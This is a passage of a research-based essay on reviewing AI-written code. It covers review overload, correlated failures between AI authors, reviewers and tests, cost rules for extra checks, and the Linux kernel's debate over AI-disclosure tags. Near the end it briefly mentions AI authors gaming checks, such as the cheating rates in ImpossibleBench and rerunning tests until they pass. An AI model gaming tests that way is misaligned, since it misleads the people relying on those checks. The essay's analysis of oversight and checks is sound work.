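Records from companies and projects support overload most clearly. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, as their company set out to double its output. Human review declined almost entirely because the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

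Reviewers kept commenting, but the number of pull requests grew faster than the number they commented on. For every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, it later had about 310. The number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

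If AI-written code persuaded reviewers by looking right, it should have received less attention than other code from the same period. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were just as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits*, which covers many organisations, reports more mixed results. People typically reviewed a somewhat smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of others, which polish might help to explain, but their comments became sparser on both kinds. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Some of the rest probably contained AI-written code too, but a shortage of time explains a fall in both groups more easily than the polish of AI-written code does.

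Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers missed more defects. AI reviewers may have raised some of the same points first, leaving people less to add, though that doesn't settle whether those tools can replace a person's judgement. The research on overload gives strong evidence that review became thinner, but only indirect evidence of how many defects got through as a result. Farrag cites pre-AI research that links low review coverage to more defects after release, which makes an increase plausible.

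### Would reversals reveal the missed defects?

At He and colleagues' company, reverts (reversals of merged changes) did not grow as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. If thinner review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have risen faster. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

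Reverts are much weaker evidence about subtle defects. For a defect to cause a revert, someone has to notice it, trace it to a particular change, and undo that change instead of repairing it. The missing ownership check in the shop's invoice function would probably meet none of these conditions. Customers would get their invoices and have no reason to complain, and a thief wouldn't report the fault. If the shop did discover it, a programmer would most likely add the check and keep the feature.

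A team's revert rate could reveal little about how many subtle defects it merges. Suppose 1,000 merged changes include 20 with obvious defects, half of which the team reverts, and 20 with subtle defects, of which it reverts one. The team then reverts 1.1% of the changes. If the number of subtle defects doubles and the team still reverts one in 20 of them, the revert rate rises only to 1.2%, even though 20 more defects have reached customers.

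He and colleagues also looked for repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold over the study period, faster than pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have cleared old faults that nobody had had time for, or repaired new ones. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no records of the reported problems.

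A team would learn more about what its reviewers miss by testing a random sample of merged changes much harder than usual. In their reruns, Qi and colleagues found failures this way that would have counted as successes based on the merge records alone.

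## Is an AI reviewer an independent check on an AI author?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to review about 84% of pull requests while people reviewed a smaller share. An AI reviewer doesn't run out of time, but it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, note that AI review tools often examine code from their own provider's models. They also found that projects merged 45% of the agents' pull requests on which only AI tools had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had commented. These merge rates are weak evidence about missed defects, since projects may leave unwanted changes for the tools to review.

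### When a second check adds protection

Suppose a team's tests miss 30% of defects and its reviewer also misses 30%. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, 9% of defects (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the defects that the tests miss, 30% get past both and the reviewer adds nothing. The reviewer's miss rate on defects the tests miss therefore matters more than its average miss rate.

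Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate efforts tend to fail together even when nobody copies. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. Let t(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability t(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

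E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

Here E[t] is the average failure rate, and the variance Var(t) measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If failures were independent, the versions would fail together with probability (E[t])². They fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a probability t = 0.01 that a version fails on each, and 10% are hard, with t = 0.5. A single version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times the rate of 0.059², or 0.35%, expected if their failures were independent. Once one version has failed, the other fails 43% of the time, because the input is probably a hard one.

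The versions might instead find different inputs hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by different methods, A and B. The probability of a joint failure becomes

E[t_A·t_B] = E[t_A]·E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. With a negative covariance, two versions protect better than they would if they failed independently. In the table, each version's failure rate stays at 5.9%, and only the inputs that are hard for each version change.

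| Which inputs are hard | Two versions both fail | Two or more of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% for every version | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| No pattern (independent failures) | 0.35% | 1.0% |
| A different 10% for each version | 0.11% | 0.3% |

When every version finds the same inputs hard, a vote among three is wrong almost as often as a single version.

The formula also fits an author and a reviewer. Let t_A be the chance that the author gets some part of a task wrong, and t_B the chance that the reviewer overlooks a mistake there. If the same parts are hard for both, the covariance is positive, and the chance that a mistake gets through is higher than the product of the two averages. Asking the same reviewer to look again has a similar limit. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this kind of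 model to ways of finding faults and showed that repeated uses of one method are not independent.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version was very reliable on a million random inputs, but two or more failed at once far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent. Several versions can still be better than one even if they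 are not. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw clear evidence of some improvement but no agreement on how much.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 initial tests and went on to the million random inputs.

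On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one mistake. Part of the specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

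Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

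The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average, almost the same as the 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each language. Voting evidently removed mistakes that one program made alone, but not the mistake that many shared. The initial tests were little help either, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

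### Mistakes that different models share

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, most of them small or no longer current, on 224 contest-style problems. They dropped programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases.

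Majority voting raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. The gain with five programs was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming language made a small difference and changing the prompt made almost none. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time.

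Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Two programs can fail on different tests and still share a misunderstanding.

Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When some of the models judged the others, they overrated models less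 accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. Both results could be true, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models give the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Some of the agreement between accurate models may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would then agree on the right one. It is therefore unclear whether better models will be more independent reviewers.

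All these experiments compare models that do the same job. A model that would have made a mistake might still notice it in someone else's code, so the results don't measure how much AI reviewers miss, but they are a reason to test those reviewers directly.

### Three Claude reviewers and 90 patches

Shen, Zhang and Wang ran such a test in November for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). They collected 90 patches that various coding agents had written for the web framework Django, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They labelled each patch using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and then corrected 11 of the labels, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

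Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the problem description and the whole codebase, run the code, and write their own tests. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high) |
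|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2 / 7 / 4 |

All nine settings accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Because these patches had already passed the tests, this is the relevant miss rate for a team that adds a reviewer after testing. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that SWE-bench's tests miss about 36% of wrong patches. If Opus at high effort then misses 45% of those, about 16% of wrong patches get past both. This estimate is rough because the 36% also covers other projects, but it suggests that the reviewer is worth having even though it is far from reliable.

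The reviewers may be better than the labels suggest. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the failing test may check something the problem description doesn't require, in which case a reviewer could reasonably accept the patch. The nine settings accepted between 35% and 74% of the other 23. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged what the descriptions require, so it could have misread a requirement in the same way as the reviewers. Two of the three researchers, Shen and Zhang, work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI review every change before it is merged, so they have a commercial interest in AI review, although the high miss rates don't help to promote it.

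The results also suggest that a second AI reviewer would add less than an independent one. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Independent reviewers with those rates would both have accepted about 13, but these two both accepted 21. A team that rejected a patch whenever either reviewer objected would have missed 38% of the wrong patches, compared with 47% using Opus alone and 24% if the two had been independent. Which patch was under review explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort explained 5%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, difficulty varied widely between patches, and much the same patches were hard for all three models. The doubtful labels probably exaggerate this overlap, because good reviewers would all accept a patch that was labelled wrong but is actually fine.

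In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the AI reviewer described the defect in its comments. The reviewer may have treated the behaviour the patch got wrong as something the problem description didn't require. A team that reads only the verdict would miss these comments, which could lead a person to overrule it.

Familiarity with a project did not make Opus a better reviewer. Shen and colleagues had separate sessions of Opus flag the reviews in which it seemed to rely on memory of the official fix. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems whose fixes it remembered may have been harder. The wording of the request can also sway model reviewers, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make them more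 likely to criticise correct code.

### Does it help if a different model reviews?

A mixture of agents wrote those 90 patches, so the experiment can't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues) tested that in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 contest problems and then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original draft or a corrected version.

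| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

The different model was the better reviewer only on Codex's drafts, where it was also the stronger programmer, which suggests that a reviewer's independence is not all that matters. On Claude's drafts, Codex fixed no more than Claude did and broke ten more working programs. Codex also repaired 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, so a model can find many of its own mistakes when it looks again. Only ten of Claude's drafts failed, too few to settle how well each reviewer handles Claude's mistakes.

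In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could have come either from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer or from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude.

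In the same experiment, Claude reviewed work only slightly better in a new session than in the conversation that had produced it. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of the errors that either found, while two reviews by different models shared between 37% and 46%. These results need more caution than those of Xiang and colleagues. Song worked alone, had no raw output for the Claude reviews, and excluded one set of them because its origin was uncertain.

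Models share blind spots, especially with others in the same family, but Codex's repairs and Song's repeated reviews both show that a second look by the same model finds errors the first one missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) goes further than this evidence supports when it argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are "two samples from the same prior", so combining them removes few errors. A team that can choose its reviewer should probably look for the strongest one first and a different model second.

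### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Tests can also reflect their author's mistaken assumptions. If a model wrote the shop's invoice function without an ownership check, it might also write a test that requests another customer's invoice and passes if the file is returned. The test would then pass because the ownership check is missing.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to problems from three sets of programming exercises. For each problem, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the exercise's own tests. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation that contained the faulty code and in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if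 it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

Tests written after the code found about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone found about 25%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models, and asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not eliminate it.

The cause seems to be that the model, once it had the code, treated it as the main guide to what the program should do. When it received both the description and the faulty code in a new conversation, its tests found hardly more faults than when it received the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* predicts the same for reviewers, arguing that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check the code against itself.

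The tests written after the code were just as thorough in other respects. Both kinds ran at least 95% of the lines on average, and models often wrote more tests when they had seen the code. Tests written from the description caught the faulty behaviour more often, even though they often triggered it less. The most likely explanation is that the tests written after the code reached the fault but expected the wrong answer.

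A team can avoid part of this problem by having the model write its tests before the code, or in a separate conversation. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written this way still missed about three quarters of the faults. The researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to detect, so the share missed in everyday work may well be lower. Some faults may also have been missed because the model misunderstood the description in the same way when it wrote the code and the tests. No model in the study wrote tests for another model's code, so the results can't show how much using a different model would help.

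## When should a check take account of the author?

A stronger AI reviewer, a set of held-out tests or a second human reviewer would each catch some of the defects that a team's usual checks miss. Each also takes time or money, so few teams can apply all of them to every change. A team could choose which changes get extra checks based on who wrote them, what they could damage, or both.

### A rule for adding a check

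Let r be the chance that a change is defective although it has passed the existing checks, d the share of such defects that an extra check would catch, and L the loss from one defect that reaches users. The extra check prevents an average loss of r × d × L per change. It is worth adding when

r × d × L > C,

where C is its cost per change, including delays and false alarms.

The earlier illustrative miss rates of 0.3 and 0.6 gave r = 7.7% and r = 14.3%. Suppose the lower values apply to one team's human-written changes and the higher values to its AI-written changes. Suppose also that an extra check costs $100 and catches half of the remaining defects.

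| Loss from one defect | Loss prevented per human-written change | Loss prevented per AI-written change | Changes worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $38 | $71 | None |
| $2,000 | $77 | $143 | AI-written only |
| $10,000 | $385 | $714 | All |

The check saves more than it costs once L exceeds C / (r × d), which is $1,400 for AI-written changes and $2,600 for human-written ones. Knowing the author affects the decision only when L is between those two amounts. At the online shop, a spelling mistake on a help page costs far less than $1,400, and a fault that exposes customers' invoices probably costs far more than $2,600. The shop can decide both cases from what the change touches.

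The upper threshold is 1.86 times the lower one because the two values of r differ by that factor. If the possible losses from a team's changes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $100,000, only about 9% of the changes would fall between the thresholds. That share would rise to a third if one group's r were ten times the other's.

A cheaper check lowers both thresholds. At $1 per change they are $14 and $26, so a team might as well run it on every change. Linux kernel developers do something like this with an AI review bot called Sashiko. They run several leading models on each patch, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). If a check takes an hour or two of a senior engineer's time and costs $1,000, the thresholds rise to $14,000 and $26,000, and the author can matter even for fairly serious faults.

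The share d may also depend on the author. Suppose the extra check is an AI reviewer that shares the AI author's blind spots and catches only a quarter of the defects remaining in AI-written changes, but half of those in human-written ones. With L at $2,000, it prevents a loss of $71 per AI-written change and $77 per human-written one. If it cost $75 per change, it would be worth running only on the human-written changes, although the AI-written ones are defective almost twice as often.

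To use the rule this way, a team needs separate estimates of r for each kind of author. Telling 7.7% from 14.3% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 350 audited changes from each group, even if the audit finds every defect. A large company can audit that many, but a small project may have switched to a newer model before it finishes the audit.

### What a label does to a reviewer's attention

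A provenance label might also help without any formal rule, if reviewers who see it read more carefully and find more problems. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether reviewers read labelled code more carefully. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and added an invented prompt. They rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one.

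Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a complex 25-line passage, about five seconds (33%) on a less complex six-line passage, and hardly any time on very short, simple passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest close reading rather than skimming. The label did not change that distance, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

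Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many the reviewers found, so the experiment leaves d unknown. The extra time may have helped, since earlier research that the paper cites links longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs, but it may also have caught nothing more. At $120 an hour, 15 seconds cost 50 cents. For a 25-line change with r = 14.3% and L = $2,000, the extra look pays for itself if it catches one more in every 570 or so remaining defects.

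Twelve of the 32 also said they changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. A test manager in the first group said they would not pay much attention to AI-written code unless they had time to spare. A developer in the second group thought AI mistakes were more likely than human ones to pass the tests. If a company tells its reviewers to be "extra careful" with AI-written code, some could therefore focus on its style and others on its logic.

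The prompt may have been more informative than the label. Fourteen participants used the prompt, either to understand the code or as a requirement to compare the code with. At the shop, a reviewer could tell from a prompt that asked only for "a function that returns an invoice by its number" that nobody had mentioned ownership, but could not tell this from a label saying that AI wrote the function.

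In another laboratory study, Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, and varied whether the students knew that a model had written it. Those who knew searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Rahman and colleagues summarise the study as showing that some kinds of checking increased and performance improved. This is the best experimental evidence that labelling code as model-written can help, but the students were repairing code, and someone deciding whether to approve a change has less reason to work through every line. Singh and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which people made approval decisions, and found no supported effect of the label.

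### What reviewers say they do

People report a much bigger change in their behaviour than these experiments detected. Of the 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, 24.3% trust them equally and 10.9% trust them more. The researchers also asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time.

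| Response to unresolved doubt | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents reported using about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-authored changes as in human-authored ones (an average of 2.90 compared with 3.03), but the methods differed. For AI-authored changes, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests, compared with 52.1% for human-authored ones, and 20.5% said they rewrite part of the logic to check it, compared with 11.1%. Just over half said they trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass. By their own account, an AI label mostly shifts respondents' effort from talking with the author to running the code.

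These answers may not reflect how reviewers actually behave. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed, but they still tended to glance at the labelled code or its prompt. Others said they had been more thorough when their eye movements showed only that they had taken longer. People evidently both underestimate and overestimate how carefully they review. The survey question about doubt also described a situation that some respondents may seldom notice in practice, because a reviewer has to feel unsure about a change before blocking it.

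Records of real reviews agree with the survey, but the difference is smaller. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Reviews were also somewhat longer at the company that He and colleagues studied. Neither result shows whether the extra effort found more defects, and the AI-written code may simply have needed more correction.

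### What projects require

Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person's involvement and 51% required disclosure. Posch, however, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions. Hora and Robbes's count is the better guide for popular projects, although smaller ones may be stricter. Projects that refuse AI-written code cite concerns about its origins, quality and accountability.

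A project that bans AI-written changes is using the most extreme author-aware check, since it rejects a change without looking at what it does. Under the rule, a ban makes sense only if reviewing these changes takes more effort than the good ones are worth, or if its maintainers object to them on other grounds, such as copyright, which an extra test can't resolve.

The Linux kernel project tried having contributors disclose AI use and partly gave this up within a year. Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. The resulting document came out with Linux 7.0 and called for an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted patches, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The tag originally named the model and its version.

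In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and provided "little or no useful information". But in the comparisons of AI-written code described earlier, models differed from each other at least as much as they differed from people, which suggests that the model's name is useful. Shortening the tag would remove the part most likely to predict a particular kind of fault.

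Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to remove the requirement, arguing that the data were flawed and that nobody had explained what they were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. One participant wanted it to answer "how do I review this patch" and had no interest in statistics. David Hildenbrand replied to a similar defence that he could not tell from a tag how the contributor had used AI, or from a missing tag whether the contributor had used it at all.

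Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October, Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing it. Of 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3, about 10% had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Laurent Pinchart argued that a project still needs clear expectations even if some people disregard them. Torvalds rejected restricting particular tools and said that contributors should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

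The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag. It still makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the whole contribution, and it forbids AI agents from signing off patches. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug must also try to reproduce it, test the fix, and state plainly what it could not build or test. This information is more useful to a reviewer than a label, because an untested fix needs more checking regardless of who wrote it.

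Maintainers also still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of changes. LPAR, a blog critical of the decision, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a serious defect. The objection is fair, because a cover letter can help a reviewer decide how to read a patch, but maintainers who want to estimate r for each kind of author need the information later, when the defects have come to light. The old system could not have supplied a reliable estimate either, though, because only a tenth of commits had tags.

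### The rule that Amazon says it does not have

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages, Amazon had introduced a check that takes account of the author. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes.

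Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune that it doesn't require such approval, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The two accounts conflict on whether the rule exists, and neither includes data on what such a rule would catch. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages or that senior approval prevents them.

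It is still a useful test of the decision rule. In one outage that month, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and customers could not check out or see prices. A defect that can stop a large shop from selling would cause a loss far above both thresholds in the earlier example, so a $100 check would be worth running on any change that could introduce such a defect, including a change a senior engineer wrote by hand. A rule limited to AI-assisted changes by less experienced staff would make sense only if senior engineers' time were so scarce that the true cost of their approval was very high.

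### When labels are missing, mixed or everywhere

Stricter checks for labelled code give people a reason to leave the label off, and the kernel developer Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor whose patch has no tag can deny having used AI. Reviewers can also undermine labels, and Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, notes that at least one kernel maintainer had been removing the tags from patches before accepting them.

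Missing labels also distort the comparison. Suppose AI wrote half of a project's changes, but only 10% of all changes have a label, about the share in the kernel. Of every 90 unlabelled changes, 40 are then AI-written and 50 are human-written. With the earlier values of r, an unlabelled change has a (40 × 14.3% + 50 × 7.7%) / 90, or 10.6%, chance of being defective. If each defect causes a $2,000 loss, a check that catches half of them saves $106 per unlabelled change and costs $100. The project should therefore check everything. If it assumed that unlabelled changes were human-written, it would skip all 90, even though checking them is worthwhile on average.

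Even an honest contributor may not know whether a label applies. During the kernel debate, one developer asked what level of assistance required a tag, and contrasted someone who has a model write a patch in one go with someone who carefully reviews everything the model wrote. Both would have used the same tag, though a reviewer would want to treat their patches very differently. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested also noting what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. This would help reviewers judge test results, because a reviewer who learned that the same model had written both the code and the tests would know to give the passing tests less weight.

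Complete and accurate labels also stop being useful when nearly every change has one. The next table keeps the loss at $2,000, so checking an AI-written change gains $43 on average and checking a human-written one loses $23. The last column gives the advantage of checking only AI-written changes over the better of the two policies that ignore the author.

| Share of changes written by AI | Gain per 100 changes from checking all | Gain from checking only AI-written | Advantage of knowing the author |
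|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$1,640 | $430 | $430 |
| 35% | $10 | $1,505 | $1,495 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $2,150 | $1,150 |
| 90% | $3,640 | $3,870 | $230 |

Labeling changes as AI-written or human-written is most useful when AI writes about a third of them. When AI writes 90%, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, the label only lets the team skip a check that the few human-written changes don't quite need. A team in that position would lose little by treating every change as AI-written.

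Checking by author has drawbacks that aren't in the table. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories that found the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected, at a time when AI-generated submissions were adding to the pressure on reviewers. Some of those pull requests were probably worse than earlier ones, but the rate would also have fallen if maintainers were growing wary of strangers, as Ts'o feared.

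### Asking what the author could do with the check

How strongly a pass counts as evidence depends partly on whether the author trained on the check, could read it, or could query it repeatedly. Whether the author is a person or an AI is only a rough guide. These conditions can differ between two uses of the same model, which may write one change without access to the tests and another after running them fifty times. They can also apply to people. Volkswagen's engineers knew the published drive cycle, and a programmer can rerun a test until it happens to pass.

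In the earlier example of repeated attempts, a passing change had a 1.2% chance of being defective if the author submitted its only attempt, and a 13.8% chance if the author had 20 independent attempts. With d = 0.5 and C = $100, the extra check is worth its cost when the loss exceeds about $16,200 for the first author and about $1,450 for the second. On the same logarithmic spread of losses as before, about 35% of changes have losses between these thresholds, compared with 9% for the human-or-AI label.

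Those figures assume that retries hide defects and never repair them, so the real gap is likely to be narrower. In ImpossibleBench, repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate only slightly. The number of attempts is a good reason to look more closely, particularly on tasks the author may be unable to do, but a team can't calculate r from it.

Teams can often answer the question without relying on anyone's honesty, and each answer suggests a different extra check.

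| What the author could do | How a team can find out | Extra check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Train on this check or a similar one | Often it can't, so it should assume so for common analyzers | A check of another kind, such as running the program on hostile inputs |
| Read the check | From the author's access to files | Held-out tests that combine features in new ways |
| Query the check repeatedly | From logs, if the author worked on the team's machines | A hidden set of tests that returns one pass or fail |

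An open-source project has no logs of a stranger running its public tests on their own machine. It is then safest to assume that the author has read the tests and run them any number of times, which is also true of most careful human contributors.

An author's access to the checks doesn't predict every difference in r. A model that has never seen a project's security scanner may still write more command-injection faults than a person would, and a submitter who can't explain a change may be unable to repair it later. The model's name and version would be more informative about the first problem than the word "AI", and a better scanner would help with everyone's code. For the second problem, a reviewer can ask the submitter to explain the change. The survey respondents seem to want something similar. When asked which two things would most help them review an AI-authored change, 33.9% chose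 a statement from the submitter such as "I can explain and maintain this change", about twice the share who chose it for human-authored changes. Only 12.6% chose the name of someone who would maintain the code, slightly fewer than for human-authored changes.
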